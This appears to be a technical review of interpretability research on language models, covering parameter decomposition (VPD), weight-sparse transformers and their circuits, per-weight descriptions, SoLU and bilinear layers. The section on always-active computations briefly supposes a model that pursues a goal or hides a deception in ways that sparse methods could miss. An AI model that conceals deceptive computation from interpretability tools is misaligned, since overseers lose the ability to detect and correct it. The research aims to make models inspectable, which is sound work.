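Braun and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, and left the embedding and unembedding alone. VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 components available. Processing an average token required 205 of those 10,000, or about 2%. This averages eight or nine per matrix, although each matrix can have up to 768 independent directions.

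To see how much of the model these components capture, the researchers ran it with different masks and without the remainder. They report the loss and the "pretraining compute recovered". A recovery of 10% means the model run this way does no better than the original did after 10% of its training.

| What runs | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
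| All components in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random permitted masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each component multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the active components, about 205 per token, the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. The increase in loss is small, but language models make most of their progress early in training and improve slowly after that, so the reduced model performs like one that stopped after an eighth of its training (last column). The model also does better with random amounts of the inactive components than with none, so they evidently still do something useful, though the decomposition labels them as unnecessary.

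The researchers compare these figures with the 10% recovered when a sparse autoencoder replaced one layer of GPT-4. They consider their result favourable because it covers all the layers. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the same rise in loss can correspond to a larger share of compute for one model than for another. Longer adversarial searches still find removals that ruin the output.

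Many of the components seem to have recognisable functions. In the model's second layer, one is active on "and", "or" and "but", another on newlines and the ends of texts, and another on the openings of texts, particularly scientific papers. In the intruder test, VPD's components scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output. This result depends on ignoring importances below 0.1, which greatly improved VPD's scores. The cut-off is reasonable because the loss is almost the same with or without the components below it.

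### The comparison with transcoders

For a more direct comparison, Braun and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders and measured how much the loss rose. They tested transcoders that each imitate one layer and others whose units can write to several layers. Because VPD components and transcoder units are different kinds of object, the researchers counted active units per module, active units per reconstructed layer, and total active parameters. At the same value of any of these measures, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did.

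But VPD had been trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's lead disappeared. The best transcoders beat it, but only under the conditions they were trained in.

The input to each transcoder was the condition that mattered. It can be the residual stream as the original model computes it, or the altered stream, which includes the errors of the transcoders in earlier layers. A transcoder that accurately reproduces its layer's computation should perform about as well on either input.

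| Method | Rise in loss, tested as in training | Rise in loss, tested on the other stream |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transcoders that trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| One-layer transcoders that trained on the altered stream | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |

VPD's rise was 0.32 to 0.42 on either stream. The researchers conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as imitate the layers. Transcoders trained one at a time did better, with a rise of 0.13 to 0.19 when each was tested alone and 0.56 to 0.99 when all four ran together.

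This is stronger evidence for VPD than the original lead, since an explanation that works only under its training conditions is unlikely to describe the layer. But the test is also easier for VPD, because VPD's training removes random amounts of components from random sets of matrices, which already includes alterations much like those in both tests.

### A stable number of components

Activation-based methods often suffer from feature splitting. Given more units, they replace one general unit with several narrow ones, so the number of features they find depends on how many units the researcher allowed. In the extreme, a transcoder could assign a separate unit to each training example, which would again make it a lookup table.

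VPD should resist this splitting for the same reason that it excludes the lookup table. If it split a component into many narrow versions and marked only one as active, the adversary could switch on the others, and their combined output would be too large. Braun and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, one, two and four times as many available components as in the main run. Each run used about 6,500 to 7,000 components, counting only those active at least once per million tokens. Reconstruction and sparsity also stayed about the same. The transcoders used nearly all their units, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. SPD had once seemed to split components too, but most of that splitting disappeared when the researchers kept masks from falling below zero.

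VPD does not find exactly the same components each time, even though their number is stable. The researchers ran it again from different random starting points and matched each component with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that components write, 0.52 for the directions they read, and 0.28 for whole rank-one components, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Transcoders trained on the final output were slightly less consistent than VPD's read and write directions, but those trained in the usual way were more consistent, at 0.81 for one-layer transcoders and 0.61 for the others.

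VPD's low consistency across runs weakens one of the tests for splitting. The researchers counted how many components in a smaller decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, and found 57% for one-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's components match poorly across runs anyway, so few would have several matches even if they had split. The flat count is stronger evidence. Braun and colleagues suggest that consistency is low because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one. If so, another research team could reasonably describe the same weights with different components.

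### Attention across several heads

VPD improves most clearly on earlier methods in attention layers. Researchers have usually studied one head at a time, but a layer can spread a computation over several heads. A VPD component covers the whole matrix, including every head's part, so it can represent such a computation as one piece.

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits their product. For each head h,

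W_QK^h = Σ V_q (U_q^h · U_k^h) V_kᵀ,

where the sum runs over every pair of a query component q and a key component k, and U^h is the portion of the write direction that belongs to head h. The number in brackets gives the strength of the pair's effect on that head's attention score. This model also rotates queries and keys according to the distance between the two positions, so a pair's strength changes with distance.

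In the model's second layer, VPD used 15 query components and 48 key components, which make 720 pairs. In the pair that stood out, the two components were active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Their interaction was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones in several heads, including the one that attends mostly to the previous token. When Braun and colleagues removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query component made no visible difference. This result is better evidence that the component affects several heads than the spread of its weights alone, which shows only that it could affect them.

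The same query component also works with a key component that is active on brackets, punctuation, newlines and some common words, about 16% of tokens in all. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. The researchers suggest this helps the model with tasks such as closing brackets.

Another query component responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It mostly matters when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is", because a query has little effect on attention without a matching key. The researchers found two such keys, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". The interaction is strong in one head, weaker in a second and nearly absent from the rest. It often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, which can be seen from the strengths of the pairs but not from a label such as "detects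 'it is'".

It is less clear why the model uses several heads for these jobs. The heads that attend to recent tokens seem to read mostly different information from those tokens, which would let the layer carry more information than one head could. But the measured differences from random matrices are small, and the researchers call this evidence weak.

### Computations that are active all the time

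Parameter decomposition produces short explanations by using components that are inactive on most tokens. One objection is that the computations people most want to find may be active on most tokens. A model that pursues a goal or tries to hide a deception might run the relevant circuits on almost every token, especially if later training has strengthened them. A method that rewards rare activity could split such a computation into misleading pieces.

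The pair of components for recent tokens shows that VPD can find a computation that is almost always active. If removing a component would change the output everywhere, its importance must be high everywhere, or the reconstruction losses will rise. But the frequency loss still penalizes such components more heavily. With the settings and batch size in this experiment, the penalty per use is about 2.4 times as large for a component with an importance of 1 at every position as for one with an importance of 1 at one position in a thousand.

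Constantly active components are also harder to interpret. Researchers usually learn what a component does by looking at the texts where it is active, which doesn't help if it is active on all of them. Braun and colleagues could identify the pair for recent tokens because its strength varied with distance in a simple way. A computation such as planning may have no such pattern. It might also need many components at every token, which would make the explanation long. Short explanations may still be possible, because the world that text describes may itself have a sparse structure, with most facts irrelevant to most sentences. But experiments on a 67-million-parameter model that has only learned to predict text can't settle whether they are.

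### What counts as a simple component

VPD also lacks a principled measure of simplicity. Without one, the entire network could count as a single component, and the decomposition would explain nothing. Limiting components to rank one helps, but not enough. Braun and colleagues cite a theoretical network that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits fall into groups of eight, and each group sums to a rank-one matrix, so eight components that do eight jobs each would satisfy the importance loss.

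The researchers added the frequency loss to prevent this kind of merging. They justify it partly by arguing that frequently used components need more precise numbers and so take longer to describe. But they chose its exact form largely by trial and error, and they say there may be other failures they haven't noticed. Some VPD components still appeared to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activations pointed along or against the direction the component reads.

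Even a short list of weights may need a long explanation. A network might use 200 components on each of two inputs, but combine them in a simple chain for one and through many nonlinear interactions for the other. VPD would score these as equally simple. Grouping rank-one components into larger mechanisms might help, but the researchers' method for doing this considers only components active at the same token position. It could therefore miss a mechanism like the induction head, whose parts may be active at different positions.

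### From attributions to an algorithm

To connect components across layers, Braun and colleagues draw attribution graphs. Each node is a component that matters on a particular prompt, and each edge estimates how strongly one component directly affects another. For an edge from component a to component b, the estimate is the gradient of b's activation with respect to a's, multiplied by a's activation and a's importance. The researchers block the gradient from passing through other components to exclude indirect effects.

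They used such graphs to study how the model predicts a pronoun after "The princess lost", and how it closes an angle bracket. After "<u,v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The graph for this prediction has 158 components and suggests that attention in the second layer carries information about the open bracket forward to "v", where it helps trigger a more specific query for an opening bracket in the third layer. When the researchers removed the second layer's attention-output components at "v", the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. Removing those in the third layer lowered it to 0.02, and the model then favoured other kinds of closing bracket.

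These graphs show which components influence which, but not what function connects them. Suppose b is the square of a. When a is 1, the gradient is 2, so the attribution is 2. The attribution would also be 2 if b were twice a, so the graph would look the same. But when a is 3, b is 9 in the first case and 6 in the second. Someone with only the graph could not tell which value to expect on a new input, or compute the model's output even on the original prompt. The gradients can also understate an influence, as they could in APD.

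Braun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet recovered the model's algorithm. They would still have to work out how components combine at each nonlinearity, particularly in the MLP neurons. They suspect that these interactions are fairly simple, because it would be hard to remove so many components freely if they all depended on one another. A preliminary analysis of the MLP layers also suggests this, though they describe it as far from definitive.

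## Training networks with few connections

Parameter decomposition leaves a trained network as it is and searches for better units inside it. Another approach is to train the network so that its own neurons and weights can serve as the units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by training language models in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. (This is a different team from the one that surveyed intrinsic interpretability.)

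### Why fewer connections might help

This approach is based on the hypothesis that a dense network may approximate a much larger network in which each feature has its own unit and few units connect to one another. If so, superposition, the overlap between features, would come from squeezing the large network into a small one, and training the large, sparse network directly would avoid it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a plan to train networks with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

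The three arrows at 120 degrees show why a limit on connections could work against superposition. Storing three features in two dimensions takes six numbers, five of them nonzero. Giving each feature its own dimension takes nine numbers, but only three of them are nonzero. Superposition is better when dimensions are scarce, but if dimensions are plentiful and nonzero weights are scarce, it is better to give each feature its own dimension.

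Limiting the number of connections also makes the coordinates less arbitrary. In the earlier example, the two identity matrices have four nonzero entries between them, and the equivalent rotated pair has eight. If the network may use only four, the middle units can still be swapped or rescaled, but they can't be mixed. Individual entries can therefore have a meaning even in places where they have none in a dense model, such as the residual stream.

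### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are similar to GPT-2 in design. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels. They trained the models on Python code that larger OpenAI models had written, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more varied code. They trained some of the smaller models on only the simple code.

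After every training step, the researchers keep the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep the same fraction of entries in every matrix, and apply the rule to biases and token embeddings too. A zeroed weight still receives a gradient, so it can become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes it larger in absolute value than the smallest weight kept.

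Training starts with all the weights in use. The number allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. As it falls, the researchers raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of nonzero weights. Cutting that number to a hundredth therefore multiplies the learning rate by ten, apart from the usual changes during training. Without this adjustment, the gradual reduction gave no benefit. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero at the end. The models in the main comparison of sizes had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights.

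The models also limit activations, though much less severely. At each point where a layer reads from the stream, writes to it or passes numbers between its own parts, the models keep only the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values. This doesn't directly make the stream sparse, because different layers can write to different channels. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse.

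One part of the model is deliberately dense. It is a table that scores every possible next token based on the current token alone, with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but the meaning of each is obvious. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens usually follow which.

### Cutting a model down to one behaviour

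Even a model with one million connections is too large to read at once, so Gao and colleagues study one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because that determines which operation can follow the variable's name.

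For each task, the researchers look for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. They describe the model as a graph whose edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a layer's read from or write to one residual channel. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges.

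The search gives each node an adjustable number. If the number is above zero, the node works as usual. Otherwise the researchers fix the node's activation at its average over the training data, for every prompt and every token. A small change to the number has no effect unless the number crosses zero, so its true gradient is useless for training. The researchers use the slope of a smooth curve instead. They adjust all the numbers to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node kept.

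Finally, they choose the number of nodes that brings the task loss to a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. They also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores to correct its confidence, but say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

Their main measure of interpretability is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges in the resulting circuit. The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, so one very large circuit raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. If a model keeps its behaviours separate, each should need only a small part of the network. But a small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers also worked through three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

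### How one model closes a string

The clearest result is the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses two MLP neurons in the first layer and one attention head in a later layer. In this model's vocabulary, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form a single token, so the string opens with `("` or `('` and the model must predict whether it closes with `")` or `')`.

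| Connection | From | To | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channel 207 | Neuron 863 | Activates the neuron on a double quote |
| 2 | Channel 205 | Neuron 2790 | Activates the neuron on a single quote |
| 3 | Neuron 863 | Channel 985 | Marks the token as an opening quote |
| 4 | Neuron 2790 | Channel 985 | Marks the token as an opening quote |
| 5 | Neuron 863 | Channel 460 | Makes the channel positive for a double quote |
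| 6 | Neuron 2790 | Channel 460 | Makes the channel negative for a single quote |
| 7 | Channel 985 | The head's key | Lets the head find the opening quote |
| 8 | Channel 460 | The head's value | Supplies the type of quote |
| 9 | The head's value | Channel 83 | Adds the type of quote to the stream at the current token |

The circuit uses only five residual channels, but a layer's reading from a channel and another layer's writing to it count as separate nodes.

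Suppose the text so far is `print("hello`. The token embeddings encode the double quote in channel 207 at the opening token. Neuron 863 responds to it and makes channels 985 and 460 positive there. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant, so its attention scores depend only on the keys, and the key is large only at an opening quote. If the score were 8 there and 0 at 20 other positions, softmax would give the opening quote about 99% of the attention. The head therefore copies almost only the value from that position, which makes channel 83 positive at the last token and raises the score of `")`. A single quote would have made channels 460 and 83 negative and raised the score of `')`.

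When Gao and colleagues replaced every node outside the circuit with its average, the circuit could still do the task. When they instead removed the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the model did badly. These tests are useful, but Drori argued in 2026 that such circuits can be interpretable yet unfaithful to how the model works.

They also checked the claim that the query is constant. Holding it at one value on all kinds of training text raised the loss by 0.000026, about 18% of the 0.000147 increase from removing the head's output. The simplification therefore preserves most of the head's benefit, but the account is not quite complete outside the task.

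Here, the weights and the operations between them specify the whole calculation. By contrast, the attribution graph for closing an angle bracket, a different task in a different model, had 158 components and didn't show what function connected them.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of them, and some of the others may serve other behaviours. Because there are so few, the researchers think someone could have found this circuit by following connections, without choosing a task first. They also looked at channel 83 across the training data. After the head writes to it, the channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this channel as a good example, and say that not all nodes are so clear.

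### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It is better evidence of understanding, because the researchers used it to predict errors on inputs unlike those in the task.

The embedding of an opening square bracket writes to three residual channels, which together produce a positive value in an attention head. This head's query is close to zero, so it attends almost equally to every token and averages that value over the text so far. It writes the average to the residual stream as a measure of how deeply the list is nested. Two layers later, a second head produces a large output only if the average is high enough, and this output favours two closing brackets.

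But the average also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the value is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. In a text of ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate a flat list from a nested one. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens but still has two opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05 and the threshold would classify it as flat.

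Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model does make this mistake on long nested lists. They also predicted that extra opening brackets earlier in the text would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and an unmatched bracket in a code comment did cause this error. Dense models of similar ability also misjudged long lists, so they may use a similar method, though the same mistake could have another cause.

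This circuit took more manual work to explain than the first. The researchers removed some parts that seemed redundant and strengthened others to compensate, which can hide superposition. To check one of these changes, they replaced a later layer's contribution to the depth channel with a simple function of the earlier layer's contribution. This raised the loss on training text by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the later layer's contribution. The six channels in their account have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without the task as a guide.

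The third circuit is only partly understood. When the code creates a variable called `current`, one attention head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type forward. Seven channels in the two heads carry this information, and they have 100 connections to the rest of the model.

### Circuit size and capability

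To compare sparse and dense models fairly, Gao and colleagues chose a sparse model and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary Python text and pruned both for every task. They repeated this for a range of target losses. At any target, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's.

This way of counting edges may exaggerate the difference. The pruning removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. If 20 channels and 20 neurons remain in a dense layer, all 400 weights between them count, even if the task needs only 30. In a sparse layer, most of the 400 would already be zero. The researchers say pruning edges directly would be better. Even so, the sparse model does the task with few connections, while someone tracing the dense circuit would have to work out which of its many connections matter.

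When the total number of parameters is fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but raises the loss, so the model is less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss.

| Change | Capability | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Smaller |
| More parameters in total, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |

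Doubling a model's width gives a square weight matrix four times as many entries, so there are more ways to arrange the same number of nonzero weights. Those weights are also spread over twice as many neurons, so each neuron has half as many connections on average. A larger model can therefore be more capable and have parts that are easier to trace.

This is the strongest result in favour of sparse training because it suggests that readability and capability need not always conflict, but it comes from small models. The researchers have not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and sparse models already need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The average circuits in the comparison of sizes had hundreds or thousands of edges, so the nine-edge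 circuit for closing strings is far from typical.

The researchers also tested interpretability by trying to replace every activation in a circuit with one of two values, because a node that is simply on or off is easier to explain. This often worked, and it tended to work better in larger models with the same number of nonzero weights. But among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, and the replacement worked less well in them. Reducing the number of connections may therefore make each node carry more information in the strength of its activation. For instance, one node in the bracket circuit has different activation levels for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

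The results only indirectly support the hypothesis that a dense network approximates a sparse one. Sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models can predict the same tokens poorly without having the same circuits. The team has also begun to connect sparse models to dense ones by training maps that translate between their activations.

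### Looking for one description per weight

A circuit shows what a weight contributes to one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters across all the text a model was trained for. They automated the procedure because even a small sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights.

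The procedure takes one nonzero weight from an MLP layer and runs the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with that weight set to zero. The KL divergence between the two predictions at each token shows where the weight matters. The procedure then gives a language model the positions that account for the top 90% of the total divergence, with eight tokens on either side of each, and the language model writes a short Python function meant to identify them. One such function returns true if the current token is "import" or "from". The language model makes 100 attempts, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest score.

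To score a function, they run the model with the weight active only where the function returns true, and again with the weight active only where it returns false. Let L₀ be the original loss, L₋ the loss without the weight, L_T the loss in the first of these runs and L_F the loss in the second. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_T − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_F − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse).

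Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If the loss is 2.0001 with the weight active only where the function returns true, the recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.0008 with the weight active everywhere else, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and its function returns true at no more than half of all positions.

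The limit on positions excludes functions that return true nearly everywhere and makes a high score unlikely by chance. A function that returned true at a random 40% of positions would recover about 40% of the weight's effect and score about 0.4, so random functions within the limit score at most about 0.5.

A function can still fit chance patterns in the text that the language model saw, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each function on new text from the same source. They also ran a stricter test on ten more samples. To pass, a function needed a high average score that was reliably above the score expected from an uninterpretable weight.

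They compared two sparse models with two dense ones. In the first sparse model, from Gao and colleagues, about 99% of the weights are zero. Drori trained the second, in which about 98% are zero, and a dense model of the same design on a collection of simple stories. The other dense model, Pythia-70m, was trained on the Pile.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
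| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match any column of these results. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version listed for the ICML 2026 conference, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, in line with the single test on new text. The figures from ten more samples are the safest to rely on, because they depend least on the choice of text.

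The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. On the strictest test, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights was about six times the other's. The Python model and Pythia differ in more than sparsity, and token-matching rules may be easier to write for code than for general text.

The sparse models did better than the dense models whichever of four language models wrote the functions, and with every number of attempts and every passing score that the researchers tried. But the percentages changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the functions, so they partly measure how well that model writes them. The functions were about equally short for sparse and dense models, so longer explanations did not cause the difference.

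The descriptions can add detail to what a neuron's activations show. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. A neuron in the sparse story model seems to detect verbs of speech. Some of its inputs raise its activity on words such as "said" and "whispered", and others lower it on "thought" and "believed". The input for "would" and "could" did not pass the test, with a recovery of only 0.27.

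### The weights without a description

On the strictest test, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the Python model and 90% in the sparse story model have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that zeros need no explanation, and that counting them makes the great majority of all parameters interpretable. This is true but not very informative, because a network with 99% zeros would count as 99% interpretable even if nobody could describe any of its nonzero weights.

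Many of the remaining weights may have roles that the functions can't express. Almost all the functions look at only a token and one or two neighbours, and they can't easily test whether a phrase refers to a person. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit discourages the model from closing a string too early, so its role depends on whether a string is already open. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, but one that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. A richer way of writing descriptions would probably let researchers interpret more of the weights.

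Other weights have effects too small to measure well. In both sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 had reliable descriptions. Numerical noise hides changes smaller than about 0.000001. Weights with effects this small may each be unimportant alone, but the test doesn't measure what they do together.

Some weights may have no single role. Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also have other functions, especially in harder tasks. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful even when there are few connections, or that their models may still be too narrow. If the first explanation is correct, better descriptions of single weights won't be enough, and researchers will have to group weights before interpreting them.

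Even a reliable description of a weight covers only when the weight matters, not what it computes. Each description also covers only one weight, so in a model with a million nonzero weights, a success rate of 15% would produce 150,000 separate descriptions, and someone would still have to work out how they combine. A researcher who followed connections from one described weight to the next would usually soon reach one with no description, which is why work on all but the simplest circuits still starts from a chosen task.

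## Changing the layers so that their weights can be read

Weight-sparse training limits how many connections a network has but keeps the usual layers. Researchers have also changed the layers themselves, to give each neuron a single meaning or to remove the nonlinearities that make matrices hard to combine. Each change makes one part of the network easier to read, but the network still has to perform the same task, so the unchanged parts may have become harder to read.

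### Neurons that compete

Most transformers apply the nonlinearity in an MLP layer to each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with one that makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

The function multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's share of the softmax. In a layer with four neurons, a feature that uses only one of them, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and is nearly unchanged. A feature spread over all four, (1, 1, 1, 1), becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and loses three quarters of its strength. This creates pressure during training to give each feature its own neuron.

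This change alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, as we would expect if ordinary models benefit from superposition. After the researchers added a LayerNorm step, which subtracts the average from the layer's values and divides the results by their standard deviation, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary ones.

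But LayerNorm can also undo the suppression. Suppose a feature produces the values (1, 1, −1, −1). SoLU shrinks them to (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06). LayerNorm then subtracts their average, 0.19, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.25, which restores (1, 1, −1, −1). The spread-out feature gets through at full strength, but the researchers looked at the neurons before LayerNorm, where its values are small. Elhage and colleagues concluded that their design may make some features clearer by hiding others, which then become even harder to find.

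Their test of interpretability could easily have missed such hidden features. Team members looked at 60 neurons from each of ten models, five of which used SoLU, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on the texts that activated each neuron most, and called the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the model with 64 layers. The team later became more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may respond to many others when weakly active.

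### Layers that multiply

SoLU changes what neurons represent, but there is still a nonlinearity between the layer's two matrices. A bilinear layer removes it. Many current language models use gated layers, which compute two weighted sums for each neuron, pass one of them through a nonlinearity and multiply the two together. A bilinear layer just multiplies the sums. If a neuron has the weight vectors w and v, its value on the input x is

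(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

The matrix wvᵀ has one entry for each ordered pair of inputs. The entry for inputs 1 and 2 and the entry for inputs 2 and 1 both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum matters. Averaging the matrix with its transpose therefore leaves the neuron's value unchanged:

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀBx, where B = (wvᵀ + vwᵀ)/2.

B is symmetric, so it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or reverses without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. With eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, each of length one, and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on,

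xᵀBx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term depends on the input only along a single direction. The equation is exact for every input, and calculating the eigenvectors requires only the weights.

For example, let w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). Then

wvᵀ = [1, −1; 1, −1], vwᵀ = [1, 1; −1, −1] and B = [1, 0; 0, −1].

The eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the neuron computes x₁² − x₂². On the input (3, 2), the original formula gives 5 × 1 = 5 and the new one gives 9 − 4 = 5. Both weight vectors mix the two inputs, but the eigenvectors show that each input contributes separately.

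The same method works for a whole layer. To explain one output, such as the score for a digit, researchers add up the neurons' matrices, weighting each by that neuron's effect on the output. The sum is also a symmetric matrix.

### What bilinear layers revealed

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this method to small networks that classify images. For handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detect its top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two detect its lower part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues generally detect patterns that count against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities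 of 0.8 to 0.9.

The weights also revealed a fault in networks trained without noise added to the images. Some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge. Without running the network, the researchers used one of these eigenvectors to construct a pattern that covered only the outer edge of the image. Adding this pattern to images made the network misclassify them more often than adding a shuffled version did. This is good evidence for the method, because the researchers predicted behaviour on unusual inputs from the weights.

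Language models are harder because their middle layers have no ready-made outputs such as digits. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the activations around an MLP layer and used the autoencoders' units as the layer's input and output features. In a six-layer model of children's stories, one output feature raises the scores of words such as "good" and "safe" after words such as "not". The feature's matrix has large entries for pairs of input features in which one represents negation and the other promotes negative words.

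This matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. A product of two features has the same structure. If n stands for negation and s for negative sentiment, then

ns = ¼(n + s)² − ¼(n − s)².

When only one of the features is present, with a value of 1, the squares cancel and the result is 0. When both are present, the result is 1, so the layer works roughly like an AND gate. An estimate based on these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's actual activation. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

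They also tested many features at once, in three language models with up to 335 million parameters. For most output features, an estimate from two eigenvectors correlated above 0.75 with the real activation, on inputs where the feature was active. But this result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, even though the language model's weights stayed the same and the autoencoder's reconstructions improved only slightly. So in deep models, the method needs data to choose which outputs to explain, and a poor choice can make simple weights look complicated.

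### The limits of eigenvectors

Eigenvectors have the same weakness as singular directions because they too are always at right angles to each other. Suppose a layer reads the first two of the three arrows at 120 degrees, squares each reading and adds the results. The eigenvectors of its matrix point along the sum and the difference of the two arrows, so neither matches a feature. Pearce and colleagues expect this to matter most when many eigenvalues are large, and they can't guarantee that an eigenvector has a single meaning. They suggest looking instead for sparse sets of directions, which need not be at right angles.

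Bilinear layers also become harder to read when they are stacked. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on these layers, traces outputs back through several of them and finds that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. Each step is exact, but the result would have too many eigenvectors for anyone to read. With 512 dimensions, there would be 262,144 for two layers and about 18 quadrillion for six.

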